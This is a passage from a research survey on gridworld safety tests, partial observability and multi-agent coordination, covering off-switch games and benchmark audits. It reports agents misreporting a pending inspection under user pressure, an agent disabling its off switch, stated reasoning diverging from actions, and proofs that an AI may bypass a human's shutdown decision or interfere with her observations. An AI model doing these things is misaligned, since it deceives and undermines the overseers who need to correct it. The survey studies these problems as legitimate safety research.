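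The list describes what each simplification may hide, but Reid and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm from short runs. It tested 12 language-model agents on simulated work tasks, with another model playing a user who pressured the agent. In one task, the agent had to review a building permit whose summary wrongly stated that all inspections had been passed. In the first turn, the agent checked the source records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. In the second, after the user asked it not to reopen the review, it wrote that it had found no blocking discrepancy. In the third, it moved the permit to final closeout.

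A test that stopped after the first turn would have recorded careful behaviour. One such case supports the claim that a short run can hide a failure, but not a claim about how often this happens. Jia and colleagues limited their own main episodes to four turns, so their results may miss slower failures for the same reason.

Jia and colleagues' results also varied with the kind of task. Language-model judges rated 47.1% of all episodes unsafe. One of those judges rated 77.9% of episodes unsafe in tasks with misleading context, and 71.5% in tasks that tested stability over many steps. Rates were lower where the limits were clearer, for example when an agent had to accept an interruption. A benchmark made up mainly of clear prohibitions would therefore have made the same agents look safer. Because they wrote the scenarios to provoke failures, none of these figures is an estimate of failure rates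 at work.

### Agents that differ from the deployed ones

Even if a grid copied the real environment perfectly, the tested agent might not resemble the deployed one. In the 2017 off-switch problem, A2C disabled the switch and Rainbow did not, although both faced the same grid and rewards. If changing the algorithm can reverse a result on the same grid, a result from either algorithm is weak evidence about a deployed agent with a different architecture.

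Another difference is that a language-model agent, unlike a reactive policy, usually keeps a record of earlier messages and actions. Reid and colleagues warn that it may behave quite differently after several rounds of interaction than it did at the start. Testing its response to each observation separately would miss this change.

They also argue that anyone who changes the wording of a prompt or adds a software tool is effectively testing a different agent. Jia and colleagues found support for the point about wording when they ran every scenario with two sets of instructions. One set described the agent as trusted to work independently within its normal duties, and the other warned that actions outside those duties were prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, although it helped less with misleading context and long tasks. The environment was the same in both conditions,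 so a safety result obtained with the warning does not apply to an agent deployed without it.

Results for one version of a model also need separate evidence before they are applied to another. Gemini-2.5-Flash behaved unsafely in more than 70% of episodes, while its successor, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, did so at a substantially lower rate. Jia and colleagues therefore describe their results as a snapshot of particular versions.

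Prior exposure to a test can make an agent look safer than it is. The 2017 suite has been public for years, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of its layouts and their solutions. A model that reproduces a memorized solution might behave well on that grid without having a general tendency to behave well elsewhere.

It is also harder to find out why an agent failed when the agent is a language model, which weakens one of the main advantages of small grids. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its action, and that agents sometimes say one thing and do another. An explanation based on such reasoning, like the finding that a model mistook an interruption tile for an object to collect, is best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by changing the tile's appearance and rerunning the episode,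 which is easy on a grid.

### Why a more realistic simulation may not settle the matter

Reid and colleagues argue that replacing a grid world with a more realistic simulation creates a problem of calibration, which means adjusting a simulation to match a particular real system. A more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general but be harder to fit to any one of them, because each addition brings quantities that someone must measure, such as the grip of a floor, the range of a camera or the habits of the people nearby.

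Traffic at the crossing shows how much these quantities can matter. If carts arrive randomly and independently on the two lanes, the number of near-simultaneous arrivals is proportional to the product of the two traffic rates. With 20 carts an hour on each lane, carts on different lanes arrive within a second of each other about 0.22 times an hour; with 40 on each lane, about 0.89 times. A simulation that assumed half the true traffic on each lane would underestimate these encounters by a factor of four, even if it modelled the carts' wheels and cameras accurately.

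This argument is strongest against rate claims. An existence claim needs only one plausible setting in which the failure occurs, and a comparative claim can hold despite poor calibration if one method is better over the whole range of plausible values. But someone who wants to know how often carts will collide in a particular building needs measurements from that building. Without them, a detailed simulation may be more misleading than a grid, because it looks realistic even though its numbers are guesses.

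### Whether simple grids can surprise anyone

Some critics doubt that simple grid experiments teach researchers much. In *All of Ram Rachum's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Rachum explained that he wanted grid worlds to make a safety problem relatable to people outside the field. He asked his critics what kind of richness they wanted, and whether three dimensions, continuous action or more game mechanics would be enough. Charlie Steiner replied that anyone can work out in advance what will happen in a grid this simple, so "surprises are very rare". Someone who wants to explain the off-switch problem can describe the grid without running it.

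Steiner judged a model's richness by the people in it rather than by its graphics. A common simplification called Boltzmann rationality assumes that a person chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value to that person and β measures how reliably they choose well. Steiner thought that if this assumption works well in a model, the model is probably too simple for researchers to learn much from it about better models of people. He rejected only grids in which the desired behaviour is simple. He did not think a complicated 3D world would necessarily be better, because it might contain an easy shortcut such as a score displayed on the screen.

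His objection applies to the off-switch grid, where a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict what a reward-maximising agent will do. It applies less well to grids with several objectives or resources that change over time, as the random agent's success on Pihlakas's regrowing-food benchmark showed.

In another forum discussion, about plans for new grid benchmarks, a critic raised a similar objection to full observability. The critic thought it would be close to trivial to build a small benchmark for the problem if people agree about what an agent should do, and the agent sees everything and cannot interfere with its own reward signal. In a more realistic setting, the agent would see only part of the world and might eventually gain control of its reward. The critic expected the result to depend mainly on whether the agent took that control, and much less on which values the grid was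 designed to teach.

The leader of the benchmark project agreed that simulations need enough complexity but pointed out two drawbacks. When an agent fails in a complex environment, it may be hard to tell whether it has the wrong objectives or can't perceive what is going on. Complex environments also take more computation, which excludes researchers with small budgets. The leader therefore proposed starting with simple grids and adding complexity gradually.

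The critic's objection applies mainly to teaching one agent what people want. A fully observed grid can still be difficult when it has several agents, because each must respond to what the others do. Littman's soccer players saw the whole board, yet the Q-learned policy never beat its trained challenger. However, letting the players see the whole board ruled out every failure that begins with an agent not knowing where the other player is.

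### Treating transfer as a question about each claim

A third view, between those of the supporters and the sceptics, is that researchers should test separately whether each claim holds outside the grid. On this view, a grid experiment is a sensible place to begin. DeepMind (2017), which released the AI Safety Gridworlds suite, called creating such simple environments "a necessary step" towards understanding safety problems, which is compatible with requiring further steps. Jia and colleagues likewise present their controlled scenarios as an intermediate step, to be followed by simulations with more uncertainty, isolated copies of real applications and closely monitored real work.

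The further evidence needed depends on the claim. To argue that two real robots can deadlock, researchers need to show that the cause exists in the real system and that nothing there reliably removes it. A claim that one communication method is better than another requires comparing both in a setting that includes the feature missing from the grid. Estimating a collision rate requires cases drawn from the traffic in question. To apply a proof that collisions never occur, researchers need to show that all its assumptions hold in the new setting.

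This position is more useful than a general verdict on grid worlds because it directs effort to the features that could overturn a particular claim. But staged testing also has limitations. Reid and colleagues point out that pilot programmes often involve closer human supervision than the final deployment, which can mask coordination failures. Each stage may bring the test closer to the target, but the last inference is still from a tested system to one that differs in some way.

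### Where the three views part

The disagreement is about what happens to a conclusion when someone adds a feature that was missing from the grid world. Adding it may change nothing, change only the size of an effect, or reverse the effect, so that the worse method becomes the better one or a safe rule becomes unsafe.

Whether a claim still holds after an experiment's setup changes can depend on how the claim is worded. When Hill and colleagues restricted what their agents could see, success with one-bit messages fell from about nine episodes in ten to about three in ten. Under the restriction, it is still true that the agents sometimes succeed, but the success rate is much lower, and it is no longer true that they usually succeed.

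Leike and colleagues argue for minimal safety checks on the assumption that added features rarely reverse a failure, which sceptics do not accept as a general rule. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which assumes that the missing features change the size of the rate and that testers can judge roughly by how much. Those who take the intermediate view want evidence about the direction of an effect before they discuss its size.

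Researchers disagree about whether a method that works best with full information is still the best under partial observability, when agents have to infer what they cannot see. They also disagree about whether a rule that is safe on a grid needs only a wider margin under continuous dynamics or becomes unsafe at every practical speed. When the interaction topology changes, the question is whether agents that cooperate in a small, fixed group still cooperate after strangers join. The answer may differ for each feature, and a claim that holds with one may still fail when two occur together.

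## What changes when agents cannot see the whole state

The proof that the two carts never collide relies on B knowing, before every step, whether A is one cell short of the crossing. Under partial observability, B has to infer this from a sensor that can miss A.

### Two looks down the same lane

An approach is a conflict if both carts will enter the crossing in the same step unless B waits. Suppose B's sensor misses A in 10% of looks and never reports a cart that isn't there. B looks once from (2, 2) and again from (1, 1), where it has to decide whether to wait.

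If cart B is reactive, it uses only the look at (1, 1), so it fails to wait in 10% of conflicts and the carts collide. If B has memory, it can also use the earlier look. Cart A advances one cell at every step, so if B saw A two cells short of the crossing, it can calculate that A is now one cell short, even if the second look misses A. B then fails only when both looks miss A. If the misses are independent, that happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of conflicts.

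Suppose a shelf causes the misses. In 10% of conflicts it hides A during both looks, and in the rest B sees A both times. B then fails in 10% of conflicts with or without memory. In general, the failure rate with memory is 0.1 × c, where c is the probability that the second look misses A if the first one did. For independent looks c is 0.1, and for the shelf it is 1. The sensor's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it whether memory will help.

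The earlier traffic estimate was 0.89 near-simultaneous arrivals an hour. If each of those were a conflict, a 10% failure rate would mean a collision about every 11 hours, and a 1% rate would mean one about every 112 hours.

With independent misses, the version of B with memory does 9 percentage points better than the version without it. In a fully observed grid, the two versions would perform the same, because the current state already contains everything that memory could add. An experimenter who tested only that grid might reasonably conclude that memory wastes computation.

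Other remedies also depend on why B misses A. If A also announced its position over a radio that failed independently in 10% of conflicts, B would miss A in only 1% of conflicts, even with the shelf in place. If B could tell that its view was blocked, it could wait to enter until it saw that the lane was clear. That would prevent the collisions, but B would wait forever if the shelf never moved.

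### Policies over histories

An agent that cannot see the whole state cannot use a policy defined over states. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, instead defines an agent's policy as a function from its history to its next action. The history is the sequence of observations the agent has received so far.

An agent that chooses actions based on its observation history has far more possible policies than one that reacts only to its latest observation. Suppose an agent has two possible observations and two actions. A reactive policy assigns one action to each observation, so there are only 2² = 4 of them. A history-based policy assigns one action to each possible history. Over three steps, with the first action taken before any observation, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories and therefore 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over five steps,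 there are 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies, so two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies.

A single agent doesn't have to store its whole history. It can keep a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

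The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ before the observation is considered, using the old belief and the transition function T. Multiplying by the observation function Z then shifts probability toward states that make the observation o likely. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a), the overall probability of o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For the carts, suppose 20% of B's approaches are conflicts and the other lane is empty in the rest. A look shows nothing 10% of the time in a conflict and always shows nothing otherwise. After one look that shows nothing, the probability of a conflict is 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1), or about 2.4%. A second independent look that shows nothing reduces it to about 0.25%. If the shelf causes the misses, the second look adds no information and the probability stays at about 2.4%.

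If a collision is as bad as 100 unnecessary waits, B should wait whenever the probability of a conflict is above 1%. Given the numbers above, it should wait after looking once and seeing nothing, but go if a second, independent look also shows nothing. To update correctly, B has to know whether its misses are independent. If it assumed they were when a shelf had caused them, it would enter the crossing with ten times the risk it had calculated.

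A single agent's belief, meaning its probability distribution over the possible states, contains all the information in its history that is relevant to future rewards. Researchers can therefore treat a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the one-agent model with hidden information, as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs.

### What the other agent has seen

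With several agents, each agent needs more than a belief about the physical state to choose its action, because every other agent bases its action on a history that only it has seen.

Suppose cart A can also wait, and it sees B approaching. A should go if B has seen it, because B will wait, but A should wait if B hasn't. The carts' positions are the same in both cases, so A can't decide what to do from the positions alone, even if it knows them perfectly. If both carts wait to be safe, neither gets through.

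Cart A needs a probability for each combination of a physical state and a history that cart B might have. If a planner has chosen both policies in advance, A knows B's policy and has to infer only B's history. If the carts come from different suppliers, A may not know B's policy either. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes the requirement as a belief over the joint state and the other agents' policies or histories, but also reports that agents trained together can succeed through simple conventions that bypass observation and memory.

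The number of possible histories grows with every step, and so does the number of combinations of those histories. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the compact state estimates that help a single agent are not generally available in decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs).

### Worst-case complexity

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 how much harder it is, in the worst case, to find a good policy when agents cannot see the whole state. They define a problem as an infinite set of instances, each with a yes-or-no answer. Each instance specifies a model, a number of steps T and a threshold K, and the question is whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least K. Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to answer grows with the length of the instance's description.

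| Model | What the agents observe | Complexity | Resources that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| POMDP | One agent may see only part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory |
| Dec-MDP | Each agent may see only part, but their observations together determine the state | NEXP-complete | Exponential time on a machine that always guesses correctly |
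| Dec-POMDP | Even the combined observations may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | The same as for a Dec-MDP |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The results in the table assume that T is smaller than the number of states. The one-agent results are older. Bernstein and colleagues added the last two rows, which hold for two or more agents.

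Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, some instances take more than exponential time. The Dec-MDP row is perhaps the most surprising, because the team as a whole has complete information. If cart A knows only its own distance to the crossing and cart B knows only its own, together they know the complete state (a, b). Dividing the information between agents that can't freely share it is enough to make the general problem this hard.

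The proof uses a puzzle that involves covering an n by n board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Bernstein and colleagues turn each puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent receives a random location on the board and must name the tile that belongs there. If the two locations are the same or adjacent, the agents incur a penalty when their answers conflict. Neither agent knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. The number 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits to write, but a board of that width has over a million cells, so a task with a short description can require a huge agreed plan. A single controller that saw both locations would not need such a plan, since it could choose two compatible tiles each time.

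These worst-case results don't show that a particular task is hard, though researchers sometimes cite them for that purpose. They establish that no efficient method solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy. For example, the fully observed crossing is a special case of a Dec-POMDP, and a one-line rule solves it. Hill and colleagues' agents also succeeded almost every time on a partially observable grid once they could send each other their plans.

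The theorem also concerns the best achievable reward when the model is fully known, and a warehouse operator may accept much less. Even guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy is NEXP-hard in the worst case, but this result again covers the whole class of problems and does not show that any particular one is hard.

Full observability doesn't guarantee that a task is easy either. Polynomial time is measured relative to the size of the full state table, which can be enormous. Ten agents that can each stand on any of 25 cells have 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint positions. Researchers have to study a particular task to show that it is hard.

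### Why an AI defers in the original off-switch game

Partial observability can also change which behaviour is best, as in the off-switch problem. The 2017 grid suite treated this as a problem of rewards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked whether an AI that tries to benefit a person, but is unsure what she wants, would leave the switch alone.

The game has one human, one AI and one proposed action, worth U to the human. The AI moves first. It can take the action immediately, which gives U; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The AI's objective is to maximise the human's payoff, but it has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows U and chooses rationally.

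Suppose the AI believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The AI gains 4 points by leaving the decision to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Let Δ be the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two choices. With a rational human,

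Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the AI thinks the action could be good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better.

This holds only if the human's choice carries information about U. In the example, if she made the wrong choice with probability e, waiting would be worth 6 − 10e, and the AI should act immediately if e were above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. For a rational adult, however, the theorem seems reassuring, because an AI that shares her payoff and is uncertain about it has no reason to bypass her.

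The game allows for an AI that lacks information the human has, which gives the AI a further reason to defer, but it has no case in which the AI knows something relevant that the human doesn't. Such cases are also missing from The Oversight Game, in which both parties have policies over full states.

### The same game with private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the AI's three choices, the shared payoff and the rational human, but give each side its own observation of the state. One of their examples concerns an AI assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human sees only the version, and the AI sees only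 the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| Version (seen by the human) | Legacy code (seen by the AI) | Modern code (seen by the AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 doesn't know which code she is approving. The average payoff from approving is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she switches the AI off. With version 2.0 the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it proceed. The expected payoff across all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

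The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human still stops the AI on version 1.0 and permits it on version 2.0. The payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. Whenever the code is legacy, the AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human whose payoff it shares.

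The reason is that the human can learn something from the AI's decision to wait. If the AI waits only when it has modern code, she can infer the code type from a request, and she blocks only the code that would crash and lose 5 points. If it also waited with legacy code, she could not tell which type it had, and on version 1.0 she would block the useful code along with the harmful code. Running legacy code without asking loses 1 point on version 2.0, which an informed human would have prevented, but the 3 points gained on version 1.0 outweigh that loss.

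If the AI could tell the human the type of code, the conflict would disappear. The human could then approve the two good combinations and reject the others, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the AI can communicate its entire observation.

The original theorem still holds under its own conditions. The file example refutes the broader claim that an AI with shared payoffs never has a reason to bypass a rational human, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world.

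Garber and colleagues argue that this is a safety problem even though the human's payoff rises from 1 to 7/4, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. If the person also values being asked, for instance, an AI that maximises the payoff in the table will override that preference.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even when the human plays optimally.

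### More information can push either way

Garber and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, giving the human more information, can make the AI defer less. If she knows everything the AI knows, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI defers every time, and if the AI knows everything she knows, there is one in which it never defers. Between these extremes, deference does not necessarily rise as she learns more.

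In their second example, the version is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the digit before the point. She can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, so she can prevent the 5-point loss only by vetoing both. The best plan is for the AI to always wait and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which gives (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

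If the human sees the full version number, she can stop code B on version 1.0 and permit it on 1.1. But she can do this safely only if the AI asks only about code B, so the AI waits for her decision on code B and runs code A without asking. Only the combination worth −5 never runs, and the payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If the AI still waited every time, the payoff would be 7/6. She gains from the extra information under either plan, but the AI defers less under the better one.

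More information gives the pair new ways of choosing which combinations to run. The best of these may have the AI defer more or less, so more information doesn't consistently raise or lower deference. Garber and colleagues construct a case in which the AI defers less when it is less informed, and others in which one additional message from the AI takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

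The shared payoff is more predictable, since extra information can never lower it if both sides play optimally. But if the human decides from her own observation alone and ignores what a request reveals, giving her more information can make both sides worse off. A designer may therefore need to make different changes to a system to get high payoffs than to get reliable deference.

### What the off-switch result assumes

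Garber and colleagues' model is partially observable but otherwise very simple, and most of its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The human and the AI share one payoff | The AI has no goals of its own to protect |
| Asking the human is free | In the first file example, if each request cost more than 2.5 points, the AI should never ask |
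| There is only one round | Neither side can learn from earlier requests or outcomes |
| The human is rational | Mistakes by the human would give the AI another reason to bypass her |
| Both sides know the structure of the game | The human can interpret a request only if she knows when the AI makes one |
| Both sides find the best pair of policies | A learning algorithm may settle on a different pair |

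Most of these assumptions are idealisations that should make cooperation easier, yet an AI can still have a reason to avoid shutdown under them. Relaxing them could make it avoid shutdown more or less often.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) relaxes two assumptions by attaching a penalty to requests and allowing repeated rounds. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator cannot see. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 points to her and a hazardous one −840, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because this is positive, she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking would incur a 100-point penalty without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and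 the hazardous retrieval goes ahead.

The harm occurs because the operator does not treat a request as evidence. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the robot. In Garber and colleagues' file example, the AI stays silent about legacy code to keep its requests informative, whereas here the robot stays silent because the operator would not infer a hazard from a request. Tong shows that repeated rounds can correct this, as the operator learns from visible outcomes and from the robot's past requests. She starts to intervene once her estimate of the hazard reaches only about 34%.

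Another response is to change what the AI is trying to maximise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of the partially observable game and proposes a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction and shutdown. One of them penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. The original game also has only one AI. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends it to several agents and finds that uncertainty can lead to deference in particular cases, a weaker result than the original theorem for one AI and a rational human.

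### Cases in which seeing less helps

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) found that partial observability had both benefits and harms in a mathematical model of learning, although the examples so far might suggest only harms. Their agents are much simpler than the rational players above. They treat each observation as the true state, usually have no memory, and gradually favour the actions that have earned more reward.

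The model replaces random individual experiences with averages. If P(s) is the share of time that the system spends in state s, the average probability of that state when an agent observes o is

B(s | o) = Z(o | s) P(s) / Σₓ Z(o | x) P(x)

where x runs over all states. The agents don't calculate B. It tells the researcher which states lie behind each observation, and therefore what the agents will learn from it.

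In one experiment, two agents repeatedly play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. In a stag hunt, neither agent gains by defecting if the other cooperates. Agents that can tell the games apart learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. When enough noise affects both agents' observations equally, mutual cooperation in both games becomes a stable outcome, with an average reward of 5 each. An agent that can't tell the games apart has to respond to their average payoffs, and defecting loses more in the stag hunt than it gains in the prisoner's dilemma.

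This benefit depends on how much noise there is and which agents receive it. A little noise lowers both agents' rewards, because they sometimes defect in a stag hunt that they have mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. Even at high noise levels, some starting policies lead to mutual defection. If only one agent's observations are very noisy, that agent learns to cooperate in both games, while the other defects in the prisoner's dilemma and earns more than 5. An experimenter who gave both agents equally noisy observations would miss this exploitation.

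Another experiment models penalty kicks in which the agents sometimes swap the roles of kicker and goalkeeper. With perfect observation, learning can cycle or become chaotic. If the agents cannot distinguish the two role assignments, learning settles down and both average rewards quickly reach zero. Their combined reward does not rise, because one agent's gain is always the other's loss. In some experiments, groups of robots have also done better with local sensing than with wider information.

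The harms of hiding the state can be just as large. In a task with two states, a single agent earns 1 point for moving to the other state and loses 1 for staying. When its observations do not show which state it is in, an agent that strongly favours the action it rates highest gets trapped in a cycle and averages about −1. An agent that explores more learns to act at random and averages 0. If the first agent remembers just its last action, it can switch states at every step and earn the maximum average of 1.

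Barfuss and Mann also tested one agent on a grid of 11 cells, where it could sense only whether there was a wall to its east or west. Without memory, it earned about a tenth of the reward that a fully observant agent did. Letting it remember either its last action or its previous observation halved the gap. With full observability, the agent did better when it gave future rewards a high weight and explored little than when it discounted them heavily and explored more. With partial observability, it did better with heavy discounting and more exploration. A researcher who chose between these settings on the fully observed grid would therefore have picked the worse one for an agent with limited sight, even though the cells, moves and rewards were the same.

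## Whether existing benchmarks test partial observability at all

Researchers who want to study partial observability usually restrict what each agent can see. This hides part of the state, but it doesn't ensure that the hidden part matters. Suppose shelving hides all of cart A's lane from cart B, and both carts start every run at (2, 2). B can learn to avoid every collision by moving one cell, waiting one step and then driving through, without needing to know where A is. The test is partially observable by definition, but a perfect score on it isn't evidence that B can cope with hidden traffic.

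Hidden information may not matter because it has no effect on the reward, or because the agent can work it out from what it currently sees. In the example, every run is the same, so B needs to track only the time. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing methods) tests partial observability only if agents do worse when they ignore hidden information that they could have remembered, inferred or received from others.

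### StarCraft by the clock

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperating agents at the time. Each learning agent in SMAC controls one army unit with a limited field of view, and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. The benchmark has 14 scenarios, each with fixed units and starting positions.

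If a game's starting state and rules involve no chance, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and agents can follow it without observing anything. Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this by training policies that knew only the agent's identity and the current time step during play. In several scenarios, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. In others, they did worse but still won many games. At least one of the two training algorithms tested produced a good policy from this limited information in all but four scenarios.

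"SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" calls partial observability "meaningful" if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it. The original SMAC benchmark had little of this. Units could see further than they could shoot, and the two armies started close together, so each agent already saw most of what it needed to choose a target.

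Their new version, SMACv2, randomises the teams and starting positions and uses more varied sight and attack ranges. Policies that knew only the time step failed on every map. But randomness alone does not make one agent's knowledge useful to another, so Ellis and colleagues also built a variant in which the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, and every other agent has a probability p of being able to see that enemy when it comes into range. Trained teams came close to solving the task in some cases when p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when p = 0.

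This difference was small until Ellis and colleagues removed a list of legal moves from the software. The list allowed an agent to attack only enemies within range, so it revealed which enemies were near even when the observation hid them. An agent could also favour attacks without knowing which were possible, because the software blocked the impossible ones. Anyone who restricts an agent's view therefore has to check whether the agent can get the same information another way.

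### How the 2026 audit measures memory and coordination

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of check to 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. It used two versions of PPO. In IPPO, each agent has an independent critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. In MAPPO, the critic also uses information from the other agents. In both versions, the trained agents act on their own observations.

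For each algorithm, Tessera and colleagues trained reactive policies and recurrent ones, whose networks carry an internal state from step to step and so have a memory. They used 10 random seeds and the original training budgets. The memory gap is

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(reactive)

where J is a policy's average return in evaluation. They paired runs that shared a scenario, algorithm and seed, and tested whether the differences favoured memory at the 5% significance level.

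A recurrent network might do better for reasons unrelated to memory, for instance because it happens to train more smoothly. Tessera and colleagues therefore also measured whether the agent's history influenced its actions. Their measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. History–action relevance is

HAR = I(H; A | O)

where H is the agent's history, A its action and O its current observation. It is the information that the history gives about the action beyond what the current observation already gives.

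Suppose cart B's current observation always shows nothing, but in half of its approaches B saw A one step earlier. If B waits in exactly those cases, the current observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about B's action and the history removes it, so HAR is one bit. If B always drives on, there is no uncertainty to remove and HAR is zero. Tessera and colleagues said that agents benefited from memory only if the memory gap was significant and HAR was above a chance baseline.

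Their other main measures concern pairs of agents. Private information flow is

PIF = I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ)

where τ is an agent's record of past actions and observations. It measures how much agent i's information helps to predict agent j's action, after allowing for everything agent j has itself seen and done.

Action–action coupling measures how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain. If cart A moves only on even steps and cart B only on odd ones, knowing one cart's action is enough to predict the other's, although neither is responding to the other. Directed action information measures whether one agent's past helps predict a second agent's next action beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. It is zero for these carts, because B's next move can be predicted from its last one, but it would be positive if B chose its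 moves in response to what A had just done.

Estimates of mutual information from a limited number of episodes can be positive even when two quantities are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but breaks the connection between those actions and the agent's history or other agents. They counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the average shuffled value for any agent under any training configuration.

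### Where memory helped

The table shows how many scenarios in each suite met each criterion.

| Suite | Setting | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Particles on a continuous plane | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | Older StarCraft maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | Randomised StarCraft maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
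| MaBrax | Agents control parts of one simulated robot | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Card game | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | Grid kitchen, fully observed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Redesigned grid kitchen | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. If it never helped, tests at the 5% level would still give about two significant results on average, so 16 is far more than chance would explain. The five Overcooked V1 scenarios are fully observable, so we wouldn't expect memory to help there. Without them, memory helped in 16 of 32.

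Overcooked is a game in which agents prepare and deliver food in a small grid kitchen. Researchers often use it to test whether agents can work with partners they have never met. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original game was unsuitable for this. Agents failed with new partners mostly because they had met too few of the possible game situations during training, rather than because coordination was difficult. Their redesign gives each agent different information and adds randomness.

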